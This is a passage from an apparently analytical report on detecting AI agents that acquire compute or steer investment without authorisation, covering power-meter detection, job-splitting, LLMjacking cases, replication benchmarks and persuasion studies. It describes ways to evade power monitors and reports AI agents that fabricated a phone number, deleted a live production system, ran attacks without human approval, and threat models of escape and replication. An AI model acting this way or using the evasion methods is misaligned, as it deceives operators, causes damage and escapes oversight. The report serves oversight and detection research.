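All these checks rely to some extent on the company's records, but a power meter can provide evidence that doesn't pass through the cluster's software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied whether a facility-wide meter could detect a large training run when the operator had declared only inference.

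The method relies on a regular cycle in model training. Many GPUs calculate at the same time and draw a lot of power, then exchange their results and draw less. This cycle repeats about once a second, but its speed drifts when a chip overheats or a network link slows down. The detector divides a five-minute power recording into 36 overlapping frames and looks for a strong rhythm whose frequency changes only slowly between consecutive frames.

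The detector was tested on simulated five-minute recordings, 200 of a facility running a large training job and 200 of one running inference. Both kinds included smaller training jobs in the background. With the alarm threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector found at least 96% of the large training jobs, even when the cycle drifted a lot. A simpler test that looked for one fixed frequency found 98% when the average frequency was steady, but only 23% at a moderate level of drift. The new detector needs at least two meter readings a second. With one reading a second, it found only 33%.

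The researchers also simulated operators who tried to hide the training. The detector still found nearly all the runs under most of the strategies. The most effective strategy hid up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but the researchers could still catch 87% of those runs by combining a day's recordings. In a small training experiment, this strategy also required 93% more compute to reach the same result.

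Combining recordings is useful even when nobody is hiding anything, because it reduces false alarms. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so testing each one separately with a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at a facility that runs only inference. The combined test raised a false alarm in about 0.15% of simulated days.

These results come from a simulated data centre, and nobody has yet repeated them with a meter at a real one. The training part of the simulation uses published measurements, but the researchers built the inference part themselves and haven't checked it against real power data. Other regular loads, such as large inference batches and the GPUs' own power management, can also trigger the detector.

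An AI developer could use this method in a pool reserved for serving customers, where no large training run should take place. It would be much less useful in a research cluster, where training is normal. The method is also designed to find large runs. In the simulations, the smallest hidden run took a fifth of the AI load, while the detector treated small background training jobs, which took about 1% each, as normal. The 56 GPUs in the worked example are an even smaller share of their cluster, so the detector would almost certainly miss them.

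The power reading also doesn't show who started a run. A training job would produce the same cycle in power use whether an engineer or an agent launched it, so the reviewer would still need the launch records to tell which one did.

A meter also measures total energy, but a companion paper, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), finds that this total alone is a weak check on total compute. The energy needed for an operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's operating conditions. On an A100, it varied by a factor of two even within one 16-bit format, so the same energy total can correspond to very different amounts of work.

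The researchers measure possible hidden work as a fraction of what the GPU could do in the declared number format. They demonstrated hidden work of at least 0.41 and, in the worst case, could not rule out as much as 1.16. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a format in which the chip runs faster. They reduced the limit to 0.059, or 5.9%, under much stricter assumptions, including that the chip's clock speed is known, that the declared work is repeated on trusted hardware, and that any hidden work resembles one of two measured types of language-model calculation. Even this limit is about ten times the 0.56% remainder in the worked example.

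Both papers assume that the operator of the facility is hiding the work. An agent with access to a few machines would usually have less control over the hardware than such an operator, and a company can read the clock speeds of its own chips. The limits are therefore probably too pessimistic for a company checking an agent's activity, unless the agent has gained administrator access.

Power readings can still reveal large errors in recorded idle time. Kimpson and colleagues measured between 63 and 96 watts on an idle A100, while a fully busy one draws about 370 watts. If the GPUs in the worked example were A100s, the 500,000 idle hours should have used between 31 and 48 megawatt-hours. If the GPUs had been busy throughout, they would have used 185 megawatt-hours. But if only 40,000 of those hours were busy, the extra power use would be about 11 or 12 megawatt-hours, which is less than the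 gap between the two idle estimates. As with the balance, the company would have a better chance of noticing the extra use in a smaller pool.

### Finding work split into smaller jobs

A large training run may also escape notice if someone divides it into jobs that each stay below a reporting limit. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank transactions to avoid reporting rules. They propose two algorithms that cloud providers could use to detect it.

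The first algorithm checks each job's total operations, its speed and the bandwidth between its machines. It classifies the job as training if all three exceed their limits, and as potential training if only some do. The second algorithm groups one customer's potential training jobs and adds up those that ran one after another, as well as those that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the combined operations or speed exceeds a limit, an inspector should investigate.

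The suggested limit for a combined run is 10²⁶ operations, which a US executive order temporarily used as a reporting threshold. For a single job, Seferis and Fist suggest 10²⁴, so that the provider keeps track of jobs that matter only in combination. They prefer false alarms to missed cases. This is reasonable when only a few companies can afford runs this large, but the false alarms could overwhelm reviewers at a developer where agents launch many jobs every day.

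Seferis and Fist argue for the method but report no experiment or measured detection rate. They assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can host the largest training runs, that these providers know who their customers are and share information about large jobs, and that a developer wants to finish training within about 18 months. They argue that disguising a job can add activity but can't remove the operations and data transfers that training needs. They acknowledge that the method could fail if developers learn to train large models in separate parts that exchange almost no data.

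A company would need much lower limits to use this approach on its own agents. On A100s at 40% utilisation, the 40,000 unexplained GPU-hours would provide about 1.8 × 10²² operations, less than 2% of the suggested limit for a single job. The company could base its limits on the size of its ordinary experiments. It could also link each job that continues training from a saved model to the job that saved it, which would connect parts of a training run even if an agent had launched them under different tasks.

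The result would show that the jobs belong together, but not whether an engineer or an agent launched them. People also split training runs for ordinary reasons, such as waiting for free machines or recovering from failures. To learn who decided to split the run, the reviewer has to find the instructions and launch commands behind each job.

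## Reading signals from cloud services and public sources

When an agent obtains compute outside its developer's systems, a cloud provider holds most of the evidence. The provider sees an account, a payment and a machine, but usually doesn't know what task the agent had or who approved it. Criminals leave the same traces in large numbers. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) reports that Amazon Web Services (AWS) decoy servers recorded about 680,000 attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software in the first quarter of 2026, and 6.2 million in the third.

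### Following an acquisition through a cloud provider

If an AI agent obtains a GPU machine from a cloud provider and keeps it for a month, the provider can observe six steps. Each step resembles things that legitimate customers and criminals also do.

| Step | What the provider sees | Innocent look-alike | Criminal look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | A new account, or a new credential on an old one | A team gives its agent a separate key | An intruder creates a second way in |
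| Identity check | A name, contact details and perhaps a document | An employee registers for the whole company | A thief uses a customer who has already passed |
| Payment | A card, an invoice account or prepaid credits | An agent spends a budget that a person granted | The bill goes to a hacked customer |
| Machine | Its type and location, and any failed launches | Software retries because GPUs are scarce | An intruder tries several types until one starts |
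| Network traffic | Destinations and volumes | A coding tool contacts a language model all day | A miner reports its results, or a thief resells model access |
| Renewal | Further payments, or a replacement machine | Someone forgot to cancel a job | An intruder returns with another credential |

An agent with a working credential can skip the first two steps. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), Google's investigators found that intruders most often got in with a stolen cloud credential. One group tested stolen keys with requests too small to trigger the victims' alerts, though an engineer who has just received a key may well send a tiny test request too. Another intruder disguised a backdoor account as an internal tool for reducing bills.

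Security researchers are another possible source of such requests. In TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies*, the security company GreyNoise describes visitors to a decoy who asked how many states the US has, to learn which model would answer. GreyNoise considered whether a hobbyist or researcher was responsible, but rejected this mainly because the requests came from servers that had long been used to exploit real flaws.

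An agent doing authorised work can supply false contact details, which look like fraud. Bollinger and colleagues describe the CRUX project, in which researchers asked an agent to publish an iPhone app. It finished with one unnecessary human intervention, at a cost of about $1,000. The agent also made up a phone number instead of asking its operators for the correct one, and nobody noticed until the researchers read the logs.

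The CRUX agent also reorganised its own work, without being asked, to cut its running costs by a factor of ten. Careful spending is therefore not a sign of an illicit budget. Payments are generally hard to interpret when lawful agents hold budgets, because the provider sees the charge but not the spending limit. If the engineer's agent rented $600 worth of machines on its $500 budget, the provider would see only another valid payment.

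A valid payment may also come from someone who doesn't know about it. An attacker found an exposed agent dashboard at METR and prompted the agent to reveal a key. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that the attacker used the key for about three weeks, and that METR valued the credits at about $600,000. METR runs AI agents as part of its work, so it might plausibly have spent that much itself, at nearly $29,000 a day.

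The type of machine is some evidence of its purpose, since people rarely rent eight GPUs to host a website, but it is weaker evidence of who chose it. *Amazon S3侵害から「わずか8分」* (@IT, 2026) describes an attack that the security company Sysdig observed in November 2025. The intruder tried five times to start one type of GPU machine, failed because none was available, and then started a different type. Anyone who urgently needed GPUs might do the same. The setup script tried to download code from a repository that doesn't exist, which Sysdig takes as a sign that a language model wrote the script, but engineers also use language models to write setup scripts.

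At the network step, a provider can compare the destinations of outgoing traffic with those used by known miners, much as a firewall alert exposed ROME. An intruder can weaken this check by working inside the victim's account. Biometric Update describes an attacker who ran a group of agents in a breached cloud, so that their requests came from the victim's legitimate addresses.

When a machine comes up for renewal, the provider can suspend it and see how the user responds. A legitimate customer will usually complain and can explain what the machine was for, while a thief is more likely to disappear or return with a different credential. An agent acting without permission might respond in either way, and a capable one could write a convincing complaint. The provider should therefore contact a person using details it had before the machine started.

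### Who directed the crimes of 2026

The criminal cases show how closely human-directed theft can resemble an AI system gathering resources for itself. In most of them, there is good evidence that people were in charge.

LLMjacking is the criminal use of stolen credentials or exposed servers to run language models at the victim's expense. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts the cost to victims at hundreds of thousands of dollars, and Help Net Security reports bills of up to $1 million. In one case, stolen keys produced more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, or at least 17 a second. The keys supplied Jet Night, a service that resells stolen model access to subscribers for about $60 a month. One person could not type that fast, but many subscribers together could reach that rate without an AI agent.

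A resale business is strong evidence that people directed the theft, because they collect the money. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes one, Operation Bizarre Bazaar, which sold access to more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40% to 60%. Researchers traced it to someone who uses the alias "Hecker".

Cryptocurrency mining is less informative. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) examines attacks, including credential theft and mining, on LiteLLM gateways, which are programs that pass requests on to paid models. Criminals have mined on other people's machines for years, so they are the likely culprits when a miner appears on a gateway. But ROME also mined, and the mining program alone wouldn't show whether a criminal or an AI was responsible.

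Some intruders now run their own AI systems on the victim's machines. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, 2026) reports that this gives China-linked hackers free computing power and reduces outside monitoring. Biometric Update describes agents that harvested thousands of credentials in less than six hours, solved technical problems and changed their network addresses without human help. But the attacker had written the prompt and supplied files that told each agent what to do. Judged by who first proposed the acquisition, this was a human decision, even though no person took part in the individual steps.

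#### The agent that looked for exposed models

In October 2026, the security company Symantec reported an agent that searched the internet for unprotected AI models and used them to plan attacks. Its operators used the name "Skynet" for a directive telling it to run tools without asking permission. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, called the agent "rogue", which could be misread to mean that it had escaped human control.

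Symantec set up a decoy that posed as an unprotected model, and the operators sent it their full instructions, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). The instructions were to find targets, steal credentials and install miners for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The request included about 74 tools. People therefore directed the agent and designed it to run without approval. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) notes that the decoy didn't execute any of the tools, so the capture shows what the operators wanted but not how often they succeeded.

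#### Agents that paid for themselves

A campaign with ARTEX, an open-source tool for security testing with AI agents, most closely matches the theoretical picture of an AI system that acquires resources to acquire more. Amazon's Moses reports that threat actors ran the campaigns, and that records of them reached the company's decoys between 3 October and 5 November 2026. The agents stole keys to AI services, checked that they worked and added them to a shared pool. They then used the pooled keys to make the model requests they needed to steal more keys.

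To the provider, this loop would look the same if an agent had devised it to keep itself running. The difference is in the instructions. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that operators gave the agents a fixed order of countries to work through, told them how to grade each stolen credential and excluded targets in mainland China. Amazon has only moderate confidence that the operators were groups linked to China, but its uncertainty is about who they were.

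#### An agent without known instructions

An AWS decoy recorded an attack but not the instructions behind it. An agent connected to a fake server that offered tools, stole planted cloud credentials and carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes. It also asked for a key to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running language models. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026) explains why AWS thinks, with moderate confidence, that the agent was autonomous. A person would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools and would probably have mistyped something. A fixed script could have worked that fast, but it could not have used tools its author had never seen. The longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when the agent changed its strategy.

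This is good evidence that a language model chose the actions, but almost no evidence of who sent the model. Clubic presents the case as attackers delegating their work to agents. That is the most likely explanation, given how many attackers do so, but an agent that had left its developer's control could have taken the same 94 actions.

The instructions are missing because a decoy that imitates an ordinary server receives only an agent's commands. The agent has to send its instructions to whatever model does its reasoning, so a decoy that imitates a model does receive them. For the same reason, a real model provider can often learn more about who directed an agent than the company that rents out the machine can.

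Logged prompts can reveal what an intruder is using a model for. In 2024, the security company Permiso deliberately leaked a key to its own Bedrock account, with logging switched on. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* reports that more than 75,000 prompts arrived over two days, most of them sexual roleplay, which suggested that the thief was running a chatbot service. Billing records would have shown only a sudden rise in use. However, prompts are recorded only if logging is already on. The intruder in Sysdig's November case checked whether the victim was logging model calls before making any, according to Techzine's *Attackers exploit LLMs to gain admin rights in AWS*.

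Even a captured prompt may not show whether a human directed the acquisition, because agents also write instructions for other agents. In the ARTEX case, the operators' country lists and excluded targets make a human author likely. But a prompt containing only "obtain more model access and continue" could come from a criminal or another agent, and an investigator would need to find the session that produced it.

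Human-directed theft is so common that an alarm for AI-initiated acquisition will usually be false. Suppose a provider finds 10,000 hijacked accounts in a year, and in 10 of them an agent acted without any person's direction. A signal appears in 80% of those 10 cases and 4% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 20. It would flag 8 of the 10 along with about 400 human-directed cases, so only 2% of the flagged accounts would be AI-initiated. The provider should still stop the activity on all 408 accounts, since none of the customers approved it.

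### The open-source intelligence study

Open-source intelligence is the collection and analysis of information available without covert access, such as public filings, satellite images and internet records. *Signals in the Noise*, published by Bollinger and colleagues in June 2026, examines how much outsiders could detect without access to an AI developer's systems. The researchers interviewed 14 practitioners from fields including AI security, cybersecurity and nuclear non-proliferation.

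They developed two threat models. In the first, an agent escapes its developer and accumulates compute, money or other resources. In the second, an agent with legitimate access to an institution gradually departs from what people there want. They consider the second the nearer-term priority, because the first requires abilities that current systems have not fully demonstrated.

The study lists 12 observable traces and rates each for feasibility (how practical it is to detect) and for the value of detecting it. Four bear most directly on compute.

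| Trace | Feasibility | Detection value |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic to model providers | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections or replication | Low, but high with regulatory access | High |
| Procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings | High | Medium |
| Continuous activity at a non-human pace | Medium | Low |

The ratings are working judgements based on interviews and published research, and the researchers call their frameworks exploratory. The rating for pace also varies within the study. The chapter on behaviour rates its feasibility as low, which matches the experts' doubts about timing. AWS's decoy suggests that pace can still be useful when combined with other evidence, such as the use of unfamiliar tools.

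Replication is hard to detect because each cloud provider holds only its own records. If an agent copied itself to several cloud accounts, each provider would see an ordinary launch, and an outsider would see at most some new domain names or security certificates. A regulator that could compare the providers' logs might link the launches. Many procurement records are public, but they show what an institution bought and rarely who or what persuaded it to buy.

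#### The dispute over traffic to model providers

According to the study's summary, traffic to model providers is the most reliable structural detection point currently available. One interviewee, a cybersecurity director, called monitoring this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy". He said that the most capable models need at least eight to sixteen GPUs in a standard configuration, and 72 or more in some others. Few companies can offer that, so an agent that depends on such a model has to contact one of them every time it reasons.

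Other interviewees were much less confident. A software engineer thought looking for technical differences between agents and people was futile, because agents increasingly use the same devices and channels. A security engineer recalled years of attempts to flag abnormal server behaviour automatically and said, "we never really succeeded at that". The study itself acknowledges that traffic volume is not a reliable signal, because so many legitimate developers contact model providers.

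The sceptics have the better case if the goal is to find unauthorised agents among authorised ones. Traffic to a model provider shows only that a program is using a model, which is routine at any firm with coding agents. Such traffic could be a much stronger signal on a machine where nothing should contact a model, such as a payroll database server. A company could list those machines in advance and investigate any connection from them to a model provider.

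Agents can also reason without contacting a well-known provider. Sysdig (2026) cites a count of roughly 175,000 publicly exposed servers running Ollama, a program for hosting models on one's own machines, and describes an attacker who used exposed models to drive a hacking tool. Traffic to such a server goes to a stranger's address. Several of the study's interviewees doubted that models on consumer hardware could do much, but attackers' choices suggest that they don't always need the best model. DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash models dominate the use of ARTEX, according to an FBI alert quoted in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026).

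The traffic between a rented machine and a model provider is also harder to observe than the word "open-source" implies. Observing it requires access to a network in between or to one of the companies at either end. The model provider can see the most because it can sometimes read the prompts, although some enterprise customers can turn off logging of their prompts and responses.

### What public transcripts can show

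The Loss of Control Observatory at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collects conversations and command-line logs that users have shared online and looks for signs that an AI system disregarded instructions, evaded safeguards, deceived someone or pursued a goal in a harmful way. Bollinger and colleagues report that the Observatory analysed more than 183,000 transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026 and identified 698 credible incidents related to scheming. The monthly number of incidents was 4.9 times as high in the last month as in the first.

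The 698 incidents are about one in 260 transcripts, but this isn't the rate at which agents misbehave, because people are more likely to post a conversation in which something strange happened, and the great majority of ordinary sessions never become public. The growth is also hard to interpret, because agents may have misbehaved more often, more people may have used them, or users may have become more eager to share such stories. Dividing the count by the number of agent sessions would help, but only the companies that run the models have that number.

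Transcripts provide little evidence about compute. If an agent writes that it has started three more servers, the transcript alone doesn't prove that the servers exist. A command-line log is better evidence because it may include the provider's reply, but it still lacks the invoice, the running time and any limit the user agreed to elsewhere. The user may also have edited the log before posting it.

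The larger gap is that the Observatory receives a transcript only if someone has it and chooses to share it. Members of the public don't see an agent that works for days inside a company, or one that has escaped its operator's control. The Observatory can find patterns of behavior in widely used systems that would matter for compute, such as ignoring a spending limit. To establish a particular acquisition, an investigator would have to use the account and time in the transcript to request the launch record from the provider.

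### Which steps models can complete

How strongly a provider suspects that an AI is acquiring compute should depend partly on whether current models can do so without help. Researchers have tested this in controlled settings by breaking down the tasks involved in replication, in which a system sets up working copies of itself. RepliBench, published by AISI researchers in 2025, covered obtaining model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), setting up on new machines, acquiring resources and staying in operation. SOCK, another 2025 benchmark, grades models on how well they replicate and how well the copies persist.

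RepliBench found that models could start cloud machines and copy weights out of systems with simple security, but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. RepliBench concluded that the models posed no credible threat of replicating on their own, but that models could gain that ability within a few generations.

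Ten attempts is a generous allowance from a provider's point of view, because an agent that succeeds only once in 15 tries has about an even chance of succeeding within ten, and it may leave nine failures in the provider's logs. Those early results suggested looking for repeated failed registrations and launches. Better models should need fewer attempts, so this signal would weaken over time.

Developers have released several generations of models since then, so the 2025 scores are best read as a minimum. Incidents in 2026 provide newer evidence, but none was a controlled test of the whole sequence. In one of Anthropic's exercises, a model opened an online account without paying. AWS's decoy agent used stolen credentials within ten seconds of finding them. ARTEX agents maintained a supply of paid model access for about a month, but they followed human instructions and used tools that people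 had built. Together these cases cover accounts, credentials and payment, but none establishes that a model has escaped, paid for its own machines and kept copies running without human help.

Getting access to a model is also easier for an agent than replicating. Bollinger and colleagues point out that an agent wouldn't have to copy its weights if it could keep calling a commercial model, and that it could do this under a pseudonym. They estimate that a very active agent might produce 5 million tokens a day for about $75. A month would cost roughly $2,250, which is small enough to go unnoticed in many companies' bills.

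### Whether identity rules would reveal an agent

Identity checks were among the steps that stopped the models in RepliBench, so rules requiring them could matter. In the United States, a January 2021 executive order directed the Department of Commerce to require cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities. The department proposed a detailed rule in January 2024 but had not issued a final one by mid-2025. Until a final rule takes effect, providers' checks depend mostly on their own policies and on other laws, such as sanctions.

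Under the proposed version, a provider would collect a foreign customer's name, address, payment source, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. It would also identify the people who own or control the account, and report to the government when a foreign customer trained certain large AI models. All of this identifies an account holder and includes no field for an agent, so a lawful agent that rents a machine for an engineer would appear as the engineer or the employer.

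The proposal has two further gaps for this purpose. It would not require the same verification of American customers, so an agent using its American developer's account would not trigger it. It also covers services on which customers can run software they choose, so it would probably not cover a service that only answers requests to a finished model, even though such a service may provide all the compute an agent needs.

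Rules elsewhere also focus on people and companies. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to collect users' real identities for services such as internet access and domain registration, and large Chinese cloud providers verify their customers' names. The European Union's AI Act regulates those who develop, supply or use AI systems, but places no general duty on cloud providers to identify customers.

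Stolen credentials defeat all of these checks, because the real customer has already passed them. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* reports a campaign in which attackers used valid AWS credentials from elsewhere, and Amazon replied that its services had worked as designed. Customer identification then gives the provider the victim's name, which is still useful because the provider can ask the victim whether they acquired the compute.

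To identify the agent as well, a provider would need to give each agent its own credential, linked to the customer responsible for it. A developer that already keeps provenance records could include the agent's identifier and task number in each cloud request, and the provider could store them with the launch record. Criminals and agents acting without permission would have no reason to supply accurate identifiers. But if a customer's authorised agents always supplied theirs, a request without an identifier would stand out on that customer's account.

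## Testing whether AI systems influence investment decisions

An AI system can affect how much compute a company buys just by drafting a persuasive paper for the board. Provenance records and compute accounts won't show anything wrong with such a purchase, because people approved it. A reviewer therefore has to estimate what those people would have decided without the AI system.

### The case that AI systems already steer investment

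The case rests on three claims: people rely on AI advice, AI systems persuade well, and an institution can drift away from what its leaders want without anyone breaking a rule. The first is easy to believe of at least some executives. Microsoft's chief executive has said that he thinks with AI, and someone who works this way may use an AI system to form a view of future demand before anyone writes a formal proposal.

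The claim about drift comes partly from the second threat model of Bollinger and colleagues, which they call institutional compromise. In this model, an agent with legitimate access to an institution's systems optimizes for the measure it was given, such as efficiency. It can explain each decision convincingly enough to satisfy the people who check it. Meanwhile, the institution adapts its work to the agent's outputs until they become hard to override. In the study's hypothetical example, the purchases made by a defence ministry's supply system gradually depart from what commanders want, and the ministry discovers the weakness only during a conflict.

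Something similar could happen with compute. Suppose a developer judges its planning system by how rarely customers have to wait and doesn't penalize it for idle chips. The system then recommends generous spare capacity every quarter, and managers approve each request because the last one worked out well. After two years, the analysts who could have made an independent forecast have moved to other jobs. Bollinger and colleagues describe the same weakness in oversight: as agents prove useful, operators review their work less critically and give them authority without meaning to.

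*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to society as a whole. It argues that small improvements in AI could gradually erode human influence, even if no AI system seeks power. It discusses a scenario from earlier work in which competition pushes institutions to automate their internal decisions and trade mainly with other automated companies. It also quotes AI researcher Paul Christiano's warning that training, like a competitive economy, can produce "greedy" patterns that expand their own influence. Similarly, companies whose AI investment advisers favour expansion might grow faster and buy more AI, and that preference would then spread without any adviser intending it.

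This account of how AI systems could steer investment is plausible, but it doesn't establish that they do. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that there is no confirmed real incident to validate their frameworks against. In their nearest example, a coding agent at Amazon Web Services was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025 and chose to delete and rebuild the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. The agent did have legitimate access, but the damage was sudden and unrelated to spending.

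*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Investment is one area where this assumption could fail, because lenders can withdraw and officials can refuse a permit, whatever an AI adviser recommends.

### The ordinary explanation

Companies have strong reasons of their own to buy compute. Anthropic's compute spending nearly quadrupled in a year, to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, and the company pays extra for short-term rentals when it runs short, which is consistent with customers driving much of the growth. Revenue from new capacity also helps pay for the next order. A developer that waits risks losing customers to a rival, and governments can speed up construction with permits and tax breaks.

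Compute use was also growing rapidly before language models could write a usable business case. OpenAI reported in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. People therefore didn't need AI advice to expand quickly, although this doesn't rule out that such advice now adds to the growth.

Construction times limit how much of today's data centre capacity could have resulted from AI advice. A data centre takes one to two years to build, so when people approved many of the sites that opened in 2026, models were weaker advisers than they are now. Any influence from the latest models would mostly appear in capacity that has yet to open.

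Total spending can't show whether AI advice influenced it, because even a substantial effect could be too small to notice. Suppose AI advice had raised Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026 by a tenth. Without the advice, the company would have spent about $8.1 billion, and its spending would have grown about three and a half times instead of nearly four. An outsider would need an implausibly accurate forecast to tell which growth rate people would have chosen on their own.

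The timing of the growth doesn't show whether AI systems influenced it, either. American Sentiment's *America on Data Centers* (2026), an online collection of comments from local-government meetings, reports that discussions of data centres there have risen 22-fold since 2022. Chatbots became popular over the same period. They created demand for data centres and gave executives a new source of advice, so both explanations predict the rise.

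Later use of the compute is weak evidence that the forecast behind the purchase was sound. When capacity is scarce, customers will use almost any capacity a company builds, so a board that relied on an inflated forecast will appear to have been right. The company's own records may not reveal the AI system's influence either, because if the system overstated future demand, the board will have recorded demand as its reason for the purchase.

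More specific records are a better guide than totals. Bollinger and colleagues suggest looking for budgets that depart from an institution's stated strategy, purchases that concentrate on fewer suppliers, and contract changes that gradually widen an AI system's role. People also change strategies and suppliers, so these patterns can only help a reviewer choose which decisions to examine.

### How well AI systems persuade

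The best evidence on persuasion is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with almost 7,000 participants. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and then rated it again. The AI systems shifted agreement by about 14 points compared with a conversation on a neutral topic. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, shifted it by about 8 points, although they had chosen the policies and been paid to prepare for about eight hours.

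The AI systems' main advantage was the amount of information they could produce. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and answered in under a second. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters given extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell when their partner was giving them false information.

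This matters for investment because an AI system can present many figures in a board paper. But the board has staff who can check them, and others in the company want the money for something else. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage over people was somewhat smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue. Directors might therefore be harder to persuade than the participants, though nobody in these experiments was deciding on a purchase for a company.

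In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to charity after talking to an AI system or a professional canvasser. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI system raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the participants who answered again. One persuasive conversation may therefore have little influence on the result if a company reviews a proposal several times over a year. But if the board signs a ten-year contract the same week, the company will still be bound by it after the effect has faded.

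In all four experiments, people told the AI systems what to argue for, so the results measure how well AI systems can persuade on someone's behalf. They aren't evidence that a system would argue for more compute without being asked.

### Whether models favour AI in their advice

A model could also shift investment towards AI by favouring it in answers to neutral questions. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus tested 11 models for this in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). They first asked the models for five ranked recommendations on what to invest in, what to study, which career to choose or which company to start. At least one AI-related option appeared in 75% of the lists, usually at the top. For investment questions, the share was 41%.

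These percentages alone don't show bias, because AI may have been a good investment and nobody knows how often it should appear. Trabelsi and colleagues therefore call the result "prominence". They used two other experiments to compare the models' estimates with official records.

In one experiment, the models estimated salaries for AI jobs and closely matched jobs outside AI. They overestimated the AI salaries by 11.0% and the others by 3.5%. The researchers then changed only the job title, keeping the occupation, place, industry and year the same. An AI title raised the estimated salary by about 10%, whereas the real difference between the matched jobs was under 3%. In the other experiment, the models overestimated how many degrees and other credentials AI programmes had awarded, by about 28% more than for similar computing programmes. Every model's estimates were skewed towards AI in both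 experiments.

This is good evidence that models rate AI too favourably in some numerical estimates. At Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, a similar error that made a demand forecast 10% too high could add $4.4 billion to the cost of a one-gigawatt site. But none of the three experiments involved asking a model whether to buy compute, and the models had no access to search or a company's data, which a real planning system probably would have.

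Nobody asked these models to promote AI, so this is the closest evidence here to unrequested advocacy. But a desire for resources is not needed to explain it. Much of the text used to train models was written during an AI boom, and models could repeat its enthusiasm. Giving a higher salary estimate for an AI engineer also does not benefit the model.

### Advocacy in public proceedings

AI systems could influence investment from outside a company by making a project seem more popular than it is. Large data centres need permits, and officials often ask the public to comment on them. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, examined all 17,419 comments on the air-quality permit for Project Jupiter, a data centre planned in the state for Oracle and OpenAI (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments raise concerns*).

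About 60% of the comments contained the same supportive letter. These comments came from about 9,000 internet addresses, and many matched a list of supporters linked to the project's website. Another 4,700 comments, most of them opposed to the permit, came from just 17 addresses. One computer sent 22 comments in the names of officials, local governments and organisations. Torrez concluded that a substantial share of the comments had not come from members of the public acting on their own, but he didn't establish who was responsible.

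People could have produced most of this without a language model. KSFR's *New Mexico residents say their names used without permission* (2026) reports that letters appeared after the project's canvassers had approached residents in at least three cities. KVIA's *New Mexico DOJ investigates alleged fake public comments on Project Jupiter* (2026) quotes a press release in which an Oracle vice president said the website had passed on every comment it received, including hundreds against the project. He also said the cases Oracle had finished reviewing were genuine comments from residents who shared a name with someone else. Neither account mentions an AI system writing the letters.

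Thousands of supportive letters are unusual for a data centre. Of the meetings that American Sentiment covers, 73% had no supporters among the speakers. This is a good reason to check who organised the letters, but it isn't a sign of AI, since people who click a button on a website may differ from those who spend an evening at a council meeting.

In the clearest case of a disputed AI campaign, air-quality regulators in Southern California voted 7–5 in June 2025 against rules that would have favoured electric heating over gas. They had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, sent through CiviClick, which advertises an AI-powered platform for political campaigns. Despite its headline, GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, says it isn't clear how the campaign used AI. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal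 clean heat rules?* reports that CiviClick's founder later denied using AI tools to write the comments.

The regulators' staff contacted 172 of the people named as senders. Only five replied. Two confirmed their comments and three knew nothing about them. That is too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 were false. The emails' effect on the vote is also uncertain. People inside the agency thought they had almost certainly influenced it, but a federal prosecutor had also threatened to challenge the rules in court.

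Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for hiring CiviClick. Even if a language model had written every email, a person would still have requested the campaign.

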